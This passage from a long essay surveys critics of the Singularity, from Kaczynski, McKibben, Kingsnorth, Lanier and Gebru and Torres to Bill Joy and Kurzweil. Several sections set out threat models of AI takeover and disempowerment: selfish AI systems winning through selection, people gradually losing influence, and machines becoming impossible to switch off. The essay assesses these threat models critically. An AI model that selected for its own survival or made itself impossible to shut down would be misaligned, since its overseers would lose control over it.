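Kaczynski wrote that natural selection "guarantees" that systems will act mainly for their own survival. Among species, selection is powerful because populations are large, offspring closely resemble their parents and the process repeats for a very long time. But states and companies are few, and a new company may be nothing like the one its founders left.

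Yudkowsky made this point with a formula in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Price's equation, a basic result in evolutionary biology, says in its simplest form that

change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness.

If half of all companies replace their staff with machines and leave 5% more successors than average, while the others leave 5% fewer, the covariance between the trait and the relative number of successors is 0.025. The share of companies with the trait therefore rises from 50% to 52.5% in one generation, provided that successors copy it faithfully. If they resemble their parents only loosely, the gain soon fades. Yudkowsky calculated that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, and estimated that companies had been through ten at most. Bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, but he thought that human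 intelligence explained nearly all of the complex features of companies.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich likewise treat empires and societies as marginal cases of natural selection, because they grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce.

Kaczynski saw part of the problem himself. Critics could ask why the great powers might not learn to cooperate as a mammal's cells do. He replied that mammals are the product of many millions of trials, whereas only dozens or perhaps hundreds of systems could compete for global dominance, and a few failures might bring all of them down. Selection among them would therefore be "highly inefficient". It is hard to see how selection too weak to produce cooperation could guarantee that every surviving system discards its people.

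His defenders could say that cutting an expense is simpler than cooperation within a body, which needs complex mechanisms. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that a single round of selection could be disastrous if one mutation disabled the mechanism that stops self-copying machines from copying. So weak selection might be enough if getting rid of people brought a large advantage.

Whether competition would eliminate people who had become useless depends on how much it would cost to support them. If machines multiplied economic output a hundredfold, supporting everyone at today's standard of living would take about 1% of it, so a rival that spent nothing on people would gain only a small edge. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of selection among types of AI, implies that such an edge could take many human generations to have its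 full effect. Kaczynski could answer that people also occupy land and use energy that a rival would want, which might make supporting them much more expensive. He offered no estimate of that cost, so his step from "useless" to "eliminated" is a guess.

Competition can also change companies without driving them out of business. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) finds that competition improved the contract choices of American car dealers who stayed in business, rather than driving out those who chose badly. This partly supports Kaczynski's argument because change can happen faster this way. A manager who sees a rival save money by replacing staff can do the same within months, without any company failing first. But it also makes the outcome less inevitable, because a manager who responds to a rival can also respond to a tax or a court order.

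### Can law and coordination blunt the competition?

Voluntary restraint does look unpromising. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a model in which companies replace too many workers even though they all foresee the harm. Dismissed workers are also customers, so each round of layoffs reduces what people can buy. Suppose a company saves $100,000 by automating, but the lost wages cost its industry $150,000 in sales. If ten equal companies share that loss, the one that automates loses only $15,000 in sales and comes out $85,000 ahead. If all ten automate, each loses $150,000 in sales and ends up $50,000 behind. Yet no company gains by holding back alone, so a promise to hold back would need outside enforcement.

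A government can change those sums by taxing automation. But Kaczynski did not expect agreements on the necessary scale, and noted that the great powers had failed to abolish nuclear weapons or limit carbon dioxide emissions. He thought even a unified world order would break down, because its members would turn on one another once they had no outside enemy, and new groups would learn to evade control, as drug cartels already do. These arguments are part of his larger claim that no society can steer its technology. The record is more mixed than he suggested, since governments did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and largely kept to the agreement.

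Boudry and Friederich give two examples of dangerous technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete for passengers who do not want to crash, and regulators investigate accidents and set standards. Some early critics of nuclear power expected companies to cut corners on safety, but it became one of the safest sources of energy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses, can fail in more ways, and is opaque even to its designers.

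The airline example has another limit. Airlines became safer partly because passengers could take their money elsewhere, but people in Kaczynski's scenario have lost their economic value and can't apply the same pressure. Law could still protect them, but only if whoever controlled the police and the army continued to care about their interests. Kaczynski cited cuts to pensions and benefits in the United States and Europe as signs of growing callousness, yet rich countries spend a much larger share of their income on such benefits than they did in 1960. Neither fact settles what would happen in his scenario, because those countries still need most of their people and his prediction is about what happens when they don't.

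### Moen's reply

In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen criticises Kaczynski's values more than his predictions. Moen points out that Kaczynski counts the harms of technology and ignores the benefits, although average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, thanks largely to inventions such as sewers, fertilisers and vaccines.

Moen suspects that a hidden value judgement explains the omission. In his 1995 manifesto Kaczynski admitted that primitive people were powerless against disease, but said that they could accept it stoically. Moen asks why modern people could not be just as stoical about bureaucracy. Kaczynski's answer was that disease is nobody's fault, whereas society imposes modern troubles on people. Moen replies that this difference matters when assigning blame, but Kaczynski was supposed to be comparing how well people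 live. Kaczynski even dismissed the legal freedom to go and live in the wild because society had granted it, a standard by which nothing an industrial society does could count in its favour.

This is a serious objection to Kaczynski's case against industrial society as a whole. It is a much weaker objection to his essay on the techies, which predicts that they will lose things they want themselves, including their lives, because even someone grateful for vaccines can object to losing those things.

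Another of Moen's points does affect the essay. Kaczynski held that no society can predict its own behaviour for long, yet he was sure that continued technological progress would end in either humanity's elimination or the comfortable servitude of Huxley's *Brave New World*. If complex societies are as unpredictable as he said, he was not justified in being so sure. He could have claimed only that competition makes elimination likely, but then he would have needed to say how likely.

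Moen nevertheless accepts that technological progress is an arms race in which people have reasons to adopt inventions before anyone can regulate them properly. He adds that the computer scientist Bill Joy saw some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning and quoted his passage on dependence on machines, and that Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, philosophers who favour human enhancement, have related worries. The two philosophers recommend stronger international institutions and research on existential risks, which Moen finds far more promising than anything Kaczynski proposed.

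### The same worry without primitivism

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies natural selection to AI systems themselves. He argues that companies and governments will adopt the most effective systems, and that selfish ones will tend to win. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection need not produce selfishness when people choose which ones reproduce. People bred many dogs to be gentle by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, and developers could select AI systems in a similar way. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and copying themselves without supervision would be very dangerous.

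*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Kaczynski's argument about usefulness, though it doesn't cite him. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. American workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and then much of their influence over what the economy produces. A state that got its tax revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to listen to citizens, and no soldiers who might refuse to fire on them. Even harmful ideologies have had to keep enough followers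 alive to spread them, a limit that would disappear if AI systems could spread them instead.

Kaczynski put much of this into step 3. Kulveit and colleagues add a reason why one institution may fail to rescue another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. They also describe a milder outcome in which people remain rich and comfortable but lose any real say in where society is going. Kaczynski's essay on the techies does not include this outcome, though it is close to the *Brave New World* he feared. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to detect the process early, such as tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes. They call the danger substantial rather than certain and think that people can still intervene, though they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible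 plan for stopping it.

The best historical evidence for the argument that states will abandon people they do not need is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. Such governments are often less accountable. Kuwait, however, has used its oil money to give citizens generous benefits, and Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, remained one. These cases suggest that states do not quickly abandon people whose taxes they do not need, and that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Kuwait and Norway still need human officials, police and soldiers, so neither is a full test.

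*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this worry mathematically. In the model, people and AI systems benefit from each other at first, but as the systems become more capable, the average person eventually ends up worse off than before AI. Faster selection among the systems makes this happen sooner, and sanctions on badly behaved systems delay it. The average can also be misleading, because most people may be worse off while a few with leverage over the AI do very well. The timing depends on numbers the modellers chose, so the model cannot be used to predict when this would happen, but it shows how regulation could delay the harm even where competition continues.

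Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic whatever people choose, and says they include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the decline. People who expect to lose their jobs and influence may organise long before it happens, just as customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money beforehand. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and states to use AI to anticipate protests. The timing of resistance therefore matters, because a strike works only while employers still need the strikers. Jedlička thinks the conflict over AI's expected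 arrival could itself be among the most disruptive events of the period, and he does not promise that early resistance would end well.

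## Objections from human limits and political power

Unlike primitivists, most people who object to the Singularity want to keep vaccines, electricity and usually computers. They reject only the goal of building machines that surpass people or turning people into something that is no longer human. Some argue that death and effort give life much of its meaning. Others argue that companies gain power by predicting the Singularity.

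### McKibben's "enough"

Bill McKibben, an American environmentalist, wrote one of the first popular books about global warming in 1989. In *Enough* (2003), he warns that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology could take people past a point of no return, at the risk of losing all meaning.

His main example of effort is a marathon. Finishing it mattered to him because he had trained for it and was not sure he could do it. If his parents had ordered genes for endurance, he argues, he could not have known whether the achievement was his or the engineers'. He makes a similar argument about death. For someone with endless time, no moment is the right one for anything. Choosing to spend ten years learning the cello is serious partly because a mortal has to give up other things that an immortal could do later.

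The marathon example gives McKibben's argument less support than he wants. Eero Mäntyranta, a Finnish skier who won three Olympic gold medals in the 1960s, inherited a mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than his rivals, yet few people would call his training meaningless. McKibben could reply that nobody designed Mäntyranta, but then he would be objecting to design, not to easy success.

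He also argues that parents would be under pressure to use the technology. If others buy intelligence for their children, a couple who refuse may leave their own child behind. *Enough already*, a hostile review by Bailey, quotes McKibben calling these "anti-choice technologies" that would take liberty first from parents and then from every later generation. Nobody chooses their own genes now, and a cleverer child might have more options, but the parents could still be in the position of an athlete who would rather not take drugs and has to compete against people who do. A ban would give such parents more freedom in one respect, though it would take freedom from those who wanted the enhancement.

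McKibben accepts much more technology than Zerzan. He does not object to gene therapy that repairs a sick person's cells, but he opposes genetic changes that parents would select and children would inherit. His position had changed little by 2019, when he published *Falter*. According to Kirkus Reviews (2019), he was open to the idea that robots would create new jobs but wanted society to adopt robots slowly, and he still opposed designer babies.

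### Kingsnorth and "the given"

Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and former environmental campaigner, goes further in *Against the Machine* (2025). His "Machine" is a whole social system. According to Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge*, it includes progress, modernity and accelerating technology, and Kingsnorth traces it back to the enclosure of common land. He thinks it has replaced people, place, prayer and the past with science, the self, sex and the screen.

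According to Pinchbeck, who writes the newsletter *Liminal News*, Kingsnorth believes that the Machine is hostile to "the given", the parts of our existence that we do not choose, and that people who hope for a Singularity treat biology as a prison. In a 2026 review, *Paul Kingsnorth, "Against the Machine"*, Fazio connects this with Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, whose plans for space reflect impatience with the limits of the Earth and of mortal bodies.

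Kingsnorth needs some way to tell the limits worth accepting from those worth overcoming. The fact that a limit was given rather than chosen isn't enough, because smallpox was also given. He counts gender transition as part of the same revolt against biology, but a person who transitions usually wants relief from distress, as a patient with a pacemaker does, and need not object to nature itself. *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, in The New Atlantis, calls his critique "frustratingly broad", but adds that this doesn't make it wrong. Gray (2025), in *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth*, quotes a passage in which the left attacks inherited culture and corporations then sell the fragments. A theory in which such different opponents serve the same system is hard to test, because it can explain almost any event.

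Kingsnorth distinguishes people who abandon modern technology altogether from those who limit their use of it, for example by refusing a smartphone. He does not ask everyone to abandon machines, and he publishes his own essays online.

### The reversal test

Transhumanists reply that people defend human limits mainly because they are used to them. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of things. One of their examples is a study of electricity customers in California. Researchers asked two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of customers with reliable service and 58% of those with unreliable service chose to keep what they had. Fewer than 6% of either group preferred the other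 group's combination.

Bostrom and Ord devised a test to find out whether the same bias lies behind a moral judgement. They worked it through mainly for intelligence, but also applied it to lifespan. With some illustrative numbers, it goes like this:

1. A critic says that raising the healthy human lifespan from 80 years to 90 would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether reducing it to 70 would make things better.
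3. If the critic says no, they believe that 80 is a local optimum, a value from which a small move in either direction makes things worse.
4. Lifespan could have had many values, and few of them can be local optima. It would be a coincidence if the present one were among them.
5. The critic therefore owes an explanation. If they have none, status quo bias is the likely reason for their judgement.

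The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, nearly applied the test to its own argument. In a report on enhancement, it worried that too long a life might be worth less, and wondered whether the thirty-year rise in American life expectancy over a century had already gone too far. But the council said it would not favour undoing any of that increase, and it did not explain why the right length should be close to the current one.

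Critics can sometimes explain why a human trait should stay as it is. Evolution may have fixed the trait at its best value, as it probably has with the size of the heart relative to the body. This argument doesn't work well for lifespan, because evolution favours traits that help people leave descendants, whether or not those traits make life good. The transition may also be very disruptive. Longer lives would disrupt pensions and careers, though Bostrom and Ord would say that the disruption happens once and the benefit is permanent. Some harms might last, however, since a dictator who did not age could rule for centuries.

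Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to take such costs into account. Suppose that pollution is about to cut healthy lifespan from 80 years to 70, and doctors offer a treatment that slows ageing enough to keep it at 80. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the pollution clears, and lifespan will rise to 90 unless somebody acts. If it would be absurd for people to take up heavy smoking to bring it back to 80, then 90 years must be better than 80, and it is hard to see why people should refuse the treatment in a world that never had the pollution.

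This argument is strong against anyone who opposes ten more years of health, but weaker against McKibben's main worry about living forever. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a note that their test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. If the best length of life were 300 years, for example, McKibben would be right to oppose immortality but wrong to oppose living to 150.

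Ending ageing would not end death. People who stopped ageing but kept a young adult's risk of death, about one in 1,000 each year, would live another 1,000 years on average. They would still have to choose what to do first, though the choices would be much less urgent. McKibben's argument from mortality therefore applies fully only to an immortality that medicine alone could not deliver.

The test also doesn't work against people who want to go in the other direction. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge this about Michael Sandel, a philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children. Kingsnorth likewise thinks that technology has already gone too far, so nobody can accuse him of favouring the present level. McKibben is more vulnerable to the test, because "enough" means that we should stop roughly here.

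Another answer comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a limited conservatism. Cohen held that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. Parents, for example, do not want to exchange their child for a more talented one. If humanity has value of this kind, a person can resist replacing it without believing that it is optimal. But this argument supports keeping human beings in existence more clearly than keeping them mortal, since parents who would never exchange their child would gladly see that child live longer.

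### Lanier on who makes technology

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped found virtual reality, objects that believers in the Singularity describe technology as something that creates itself. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) says a wealthy and influential technical subculture believes in a "historical determinism" in which machines will inevitably become smarter than people and take over. He says that people who welcome that future and people who dread it both accept this story, which leaves out the engineers, owners and users whose decisions determine what machines do.

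Lanier's best example is automatic translation. For decades researchers tried and failed to find a compact set of rules for translating between languages. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by matching phrases against a huge collection of human translations. The service needs new examples every day because slang and current events change, and companies take these examples from millions of translators without paying them. Presenting the result as an intelligent being hides the translators' work. Lanier compares them to labourers who build a pyramid for a god when an elite gets the benefit.

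Lanier finds a similar effect in small design decisions. In *What Do You Do When the Techies Are Crazier Than the Luddites?*, an excerpt from his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*, he complains that Microsoft Word decides he is writing an indented outline. The feature makes more work for the user, who has to outguess the software, and he thinks its real function is to promote the idea that computers understand people. His larger fear is that programmers who think the Singularity is close will stop designing technology to serve humans and prepare for the Singularity instead.

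Macdonald (2010), a writer on technology and design, replied that Lanier neglects wider social trends and so ends up endorsing the idea he condemns, that technology has agency. Macdonald is partly right, since a badly designed website does not turn people into a crowd on its own. But Lanier can consistently say that software influences people and that other people chose to write it that way.

Lanier also called AI a "fake thing", an idea so poorly constructed that it amounted to fraud, and said that it would be less of a threat if it were real. That was an arguable description of translation software in 2014, but it does not fit systems that solve open problems in mathematics, because nobody could have copied those answers from a human expert. His point about payment does not depend on this claim, because today's models still learned from text that people wrote. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to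 pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement only partly supports Lanier, because the judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use.

### The TESCREAL paper

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they trace the goal to seven overlapping movements. Their acronym for the movements, TESCREAL, lists them roughly in the order they arose.

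| Letters | Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | Use technology to go beyond human biological limits |
| E | Extropianism | Become posthuman and settle space; the first organised transhumanist movement |
| S | Singularitarianism | Superhuman intelligence is coming, and people should help bring it about safely |
| C | Cosmism, in its modern form | Spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
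| R | Rationalism | Learn to reason and decide better, in a community that grew up around Yudkowsky |
| EA | Effective altruism | Use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| L | Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important moral considerations |

Torres was once a longtermist, and Gebru founded the DAIR Institute. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that the two wrote the paper to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

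They argue that the goal has its roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they distinguish two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists tried to control who had children, which took generations. The second wave came with genetic engineering, which might alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two, because first-wave eugenicists developed it. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

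The rest of the evidence concerns living people, some of whom have been involved in several of the movements. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with a leading effective altruist organisation. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who co-edited the first book on AGI, also wrote a Cosmist manifesto. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between Gebru and Torres, Gebru says that reading Goertzel convinced her that the link to eugenics was direct. Gebru and Torres also point to the movements' preoccupation with IQ, and to prominent members who cite Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence.

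Huxley's career is weak evidence against present-day transhumanists. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and using them does not make a medical researcher a eugenicist. Attitudes that persist among transhumanists today would matter more, but a collection of offensive quotations cannot show how common they are. Many first-wave eugenicists also used force, including sterilising people against their will, whereas most transhumanists want individuals to choose. Torres replies that a liberal programme would end up restricting freedom in practice. This objection is close to McKibben's argument about pressure on parents, and it deserves an answer because it does not depend on transhumanism's link to Huxley.

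It is also unclear whether companies need an ideology to want AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Gebru and Torres grant that many people working on AGI do not hold TESCREAL views, but maintain that these views drive the race. The views may well explain who founded and first funded some of the laboratories, but ordinary commercial motives could explain most of the investment since.

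Gebru and Torres also make an argument about safety that does not depend on their claims about eugenics. An engineer can test a product with a defined purpose, such as a braking system, in the conditions it will meet. If a company says that its system can do anything, nobody can list those conditions. Gebru and Torres conclude that such systems are inherently unsafe and that developers should build "well-scoped" ones. Developers do test general models for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which addresses part of the problem, but no set of tests covers every use.

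Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, finds the term useful for one thing, identifying assumptions that opponents share and an outsider might miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI causes deaths, but both assume that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan objects, however, that Torres writes as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also notes that Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and asks what would happen to premature babies and others who need technology to survive. If Torres means a complete halt, that position is closer to primitivism than McKibben's is, though it would not remove existing hospitals.

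### Superintelligence as a political story

O'Sullivan focuses less on the origins of these beliefs than on what companies gain from them. He calls this process "the manufacture of inevitability". Executives say that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. Investors put in money, researchers follow it, and governments hold back to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI then lack funds, and the prediction looks more credible. If the investment fails, he adds, the public will bear much of the cost.

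O'Sullivan uses OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 to test the companies' motives. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire him and anyone who followed, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the companies abandoned their talk of saving humanity as soon as it conflicted with profit. The episode shows that the board had less power than its legal position suggested, but several board members appear to have acted partly because they took the mission seriously, so it is not evidence that the fears were insincere.

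O'Sullivan observes that since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. That is soon enough to attract money but far enough away that the researchers avoid being held accountable. The criticism was fair for the older forecasts, but it is weaker against people who now point to results anyone can check, such as the mathematical papers OpenAI released in October 2026.

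His claim that warnings of catastrophe help companies avoid regulation is also doubtful. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example of attention to speculative dangers, but the order placed its strictest reporting duties on the developers of the largest models, the same companies that the warnings supposedly protect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some people have also given up money or position to issue these warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

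Still, O'Sullivan does not want to abolish AI. He recommends Indigenous organisations that control how others use their communities' data, unions that negotiate over the software that manages their members, and citizens' assemblies with authority over facial recognition. He says people can debate AI policy without understanding the technology, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding an engine.

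### Does the Singularity distract from present harms?

O'Sullivan also accuses believers in superintelligence of ignoring present harms. While governments prepare for hypothetical machines, software already sets the pace for warehouse workers, and poorly paid moderators in the Global South look at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made an earlier version of the charge in *The Singularity* (2015), where he compared the idea to an urban legend with some scientific plausibility and an enjoyably frightening ending. He thought the alarm distracted people from the nearer danger of handing control to machines that cannot think. Each step towards this makes sense by itself. It would be foolish to do long sums by hand, and a doctor who overruled a more accurate diagnostic program would risk a lawsuit. But people tend to overestimate how much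 such programs understand, and they lose skills they no longer practise.

There is now some evidence for the loss of skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before they started using AI. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

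Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) used survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to test whether fear of superintelligence draws attention away from such problems. Participants who read headlines about AI threatening humanity became more worried about that threat, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more to begin with. This is evidence against the claim that the fear distracts the public. It is little evidence about whether the fear diverts budgets or legislators' time, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry.

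Brennan gives a similar reply about money, noting that large effective altruist funders pay for both malaria nets and work on AI risk. Brennan thinks the underlying disagreement is factual. Whether people regard work on AI risk as a distraction depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years or find that idea absurd, regardless of how much moral importance they give the future.

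In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take both current and long-term risks seriously. They argue that extreme predictions, whether hopeful or fearful, lead to poor analysis and weaken efforts to govern AI. A rule that holds companies accountable for the damage their systems cause would be useful whether the damage is a wrongly refused loan or something much worse.

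### What the public opposition asks for

Opposition to AI has spread well beyond writers and academics, and most opponents want conditions placed on its development. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental and community groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, because of electricity bills, water use and pollution. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction until the country had adopted safeguards. Residents who oppose a data centre because it will raise the price of electricity want affordable electricity, so they don't share Zerzan's rejection of industrial technology.

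Another campaign targets the Singularity itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The ban would not apply to existing AI. The signatories ranged from Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce such a ban.

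Polling suggests that the public makes similar distinctions. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. Yet nearly three-quarters would let AI help them with everyday tasks at least a little. Most wanted it to play some part in forecasting the weather and developing medicines. About as many wanted it to play no part in advising people about their faith, and two-thirds wanted it to play none in judging whether two people could fall in love. That looks more like McKibben's position than Kingsnorth's, because people welcome AI as a tool but object to its use in parts of life that they think should remain human.

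### If the forecast proved correct

If superintelligent machines arrived and could do what Kurzweil expects, McKibben's argument about meaning would become more urgent, because people would face the choice he describes. They might also find that he was wrong, if those who lived for centuries still cared about what they did. Kingsnorth would have no reason to change his mind, since he never denied that the Machine was powerful.

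Dennett's warning would be only partly right if machines came to understand more than people. Such machines would not be "clueless", and his complaint that they lacked the competence to hold authority would fail, but people would still lose skills by relying on them. The charge of distraction would look much weaker, at least if the machines arrived soon, because governments would have been right to spend time preparing. The warehouse workers would still have had a just complaint.

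Lanier's claim about agency would largely hold even if superintelligence arrived on schedule, although his description of AI as a fake would not. A correct forecast does not prove that the event was inevitable. Someone who predicted in 1961 that Americans would reach the Moon within the decade was right, but only because Congress kept paying for it. Superintelligence would likewise have arrived because particular people financed it, built it and decided not to stop. O'Sullivan says that his proposals for democratic control do not depend on whether AGI arrives. This is true of his principle that the public should decide, but the practical part is less secure. A citizens' assembly can govern facial recognition because officials can switch it off, and it could govern a superintelligence only if somebody could still switch that off too.

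## Critics who expect the Singularity and fear it

Some critics think the Singularity is coming and expect it to be a disaster. They accept much of what Good and Kurzweil predicted, including machines that surpass people within decades. Few of them dislike technology in general, and several helped to build it.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote the best-known early warning. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) could lead to human extinction. He wanted people to give up some of the research.

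### From a hotel bar to relinquishment

Joy's worry began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Joy had regarded such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil as an inventor. Searle's objection did little to lessen the worry, because a machine can be dangerous without being conscious.

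Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book. The passage that troubled Joy most came from Kaczynski's 1995 manifesto, but Kurzweil didn't reveal this until the following page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had severely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called the attacks murderous but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning".

The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two outcomes. In one, people hand over their decisions a few at a time because the machines' decisions bring better results, so the machines don't have to rebel to gain control. Eventually the system becomes too complex for anyone to run without them, and switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control and does not need anyone else, as in Kaczynski's later essay on the techies. The elite might kill the rest, or keep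 them fed and busy, like domestic animals.

Joy raised the problem with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That is little comfort, since in Kaczynski's passage people lose control by getting used to each small step.

Joy thought self-replication made the new technologies more dangerous than the old ones. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, a microbe or a molecule-sized machine might copy itself. If the number doubled every hour, one replicator would become about a trillion in 40 hours. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had warned in the 1980s that self-replicating artificial bacteria could reduce the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnologists call this threat the "grey goo" problem.

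Joy also expected destruction to become easier. Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large plants, but he thought small groups could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His main fear about genetic engineering was that somebody would release a plague, by accident or on purpose.

Joy was not reassured by proposed defences. Drexler had suggested an artificial immune system for the whole biosphere, and Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself. He saw relinquishment, which means giving up research into technologies that are too dangerous, as the only realistic choice. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, and scientists would need the courage to report violations. America's decision to abandon biological weapons gave him hope. He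 never listed the research that should stop, and his critics took him to mean whole fields.

### Joy's forecasts, 26 years later

Joy expected that by 2030 companies would be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. The number follows from a common version of Moore's law, in which computing power doubles every 18 months. Over 30 years, 20 doublings multiply computing power by about 1.05 million.

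Joy was roughly right about AI hardware. A good personal computer in 2000 could do around a billion calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about a quadrillion of the low-precision calculations that AI models use, a million times as many. For more precise arithmetic, it is only tens of thousands of times as fast. Joy expected the gains to come from circuits made of individual molecules, but engineers instead kept shrinking silicon transistors and ran more of them in parallel.

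He thought a breakthrough to nanotechnology "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built a general-purpose one. He was closer to right about biology. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The team members were experienced virologists, so knowledge still mattered very much, but they did not need a national weapons programme.

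Joy also thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* doubted at the time that a robotic world would come in our lifetimes, or at all. It cited the "relative failure" of artificial intelligence and wondered whether some law of nature stopped a machine from being more intelligent than its inventor. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that their makers could not, so any such law does not cover mathematics.

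Joy's idea of cheap destruction applies only partly to advanced AI. Training a leading model takes data centres that cost billions of dollars, which small groups cannot afford. But once somebody publishes or steals the finished model, running a copy is far cheaper.

### Kurzweil and More reply

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with much of this and disagreed with Joy more about the remedy than about the danger. He had often defended Joy's scenarios against people who thought them technically impossible. Joy's essay quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a chance of failure not far below half.

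Kurzweil argued that giving up whole fields of research would deny treatments to millions of sick people and would also fail, because the work would continue underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. He quoted Kaczynski and agreed with him that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because medicine depends on chemistry, computing and much else.

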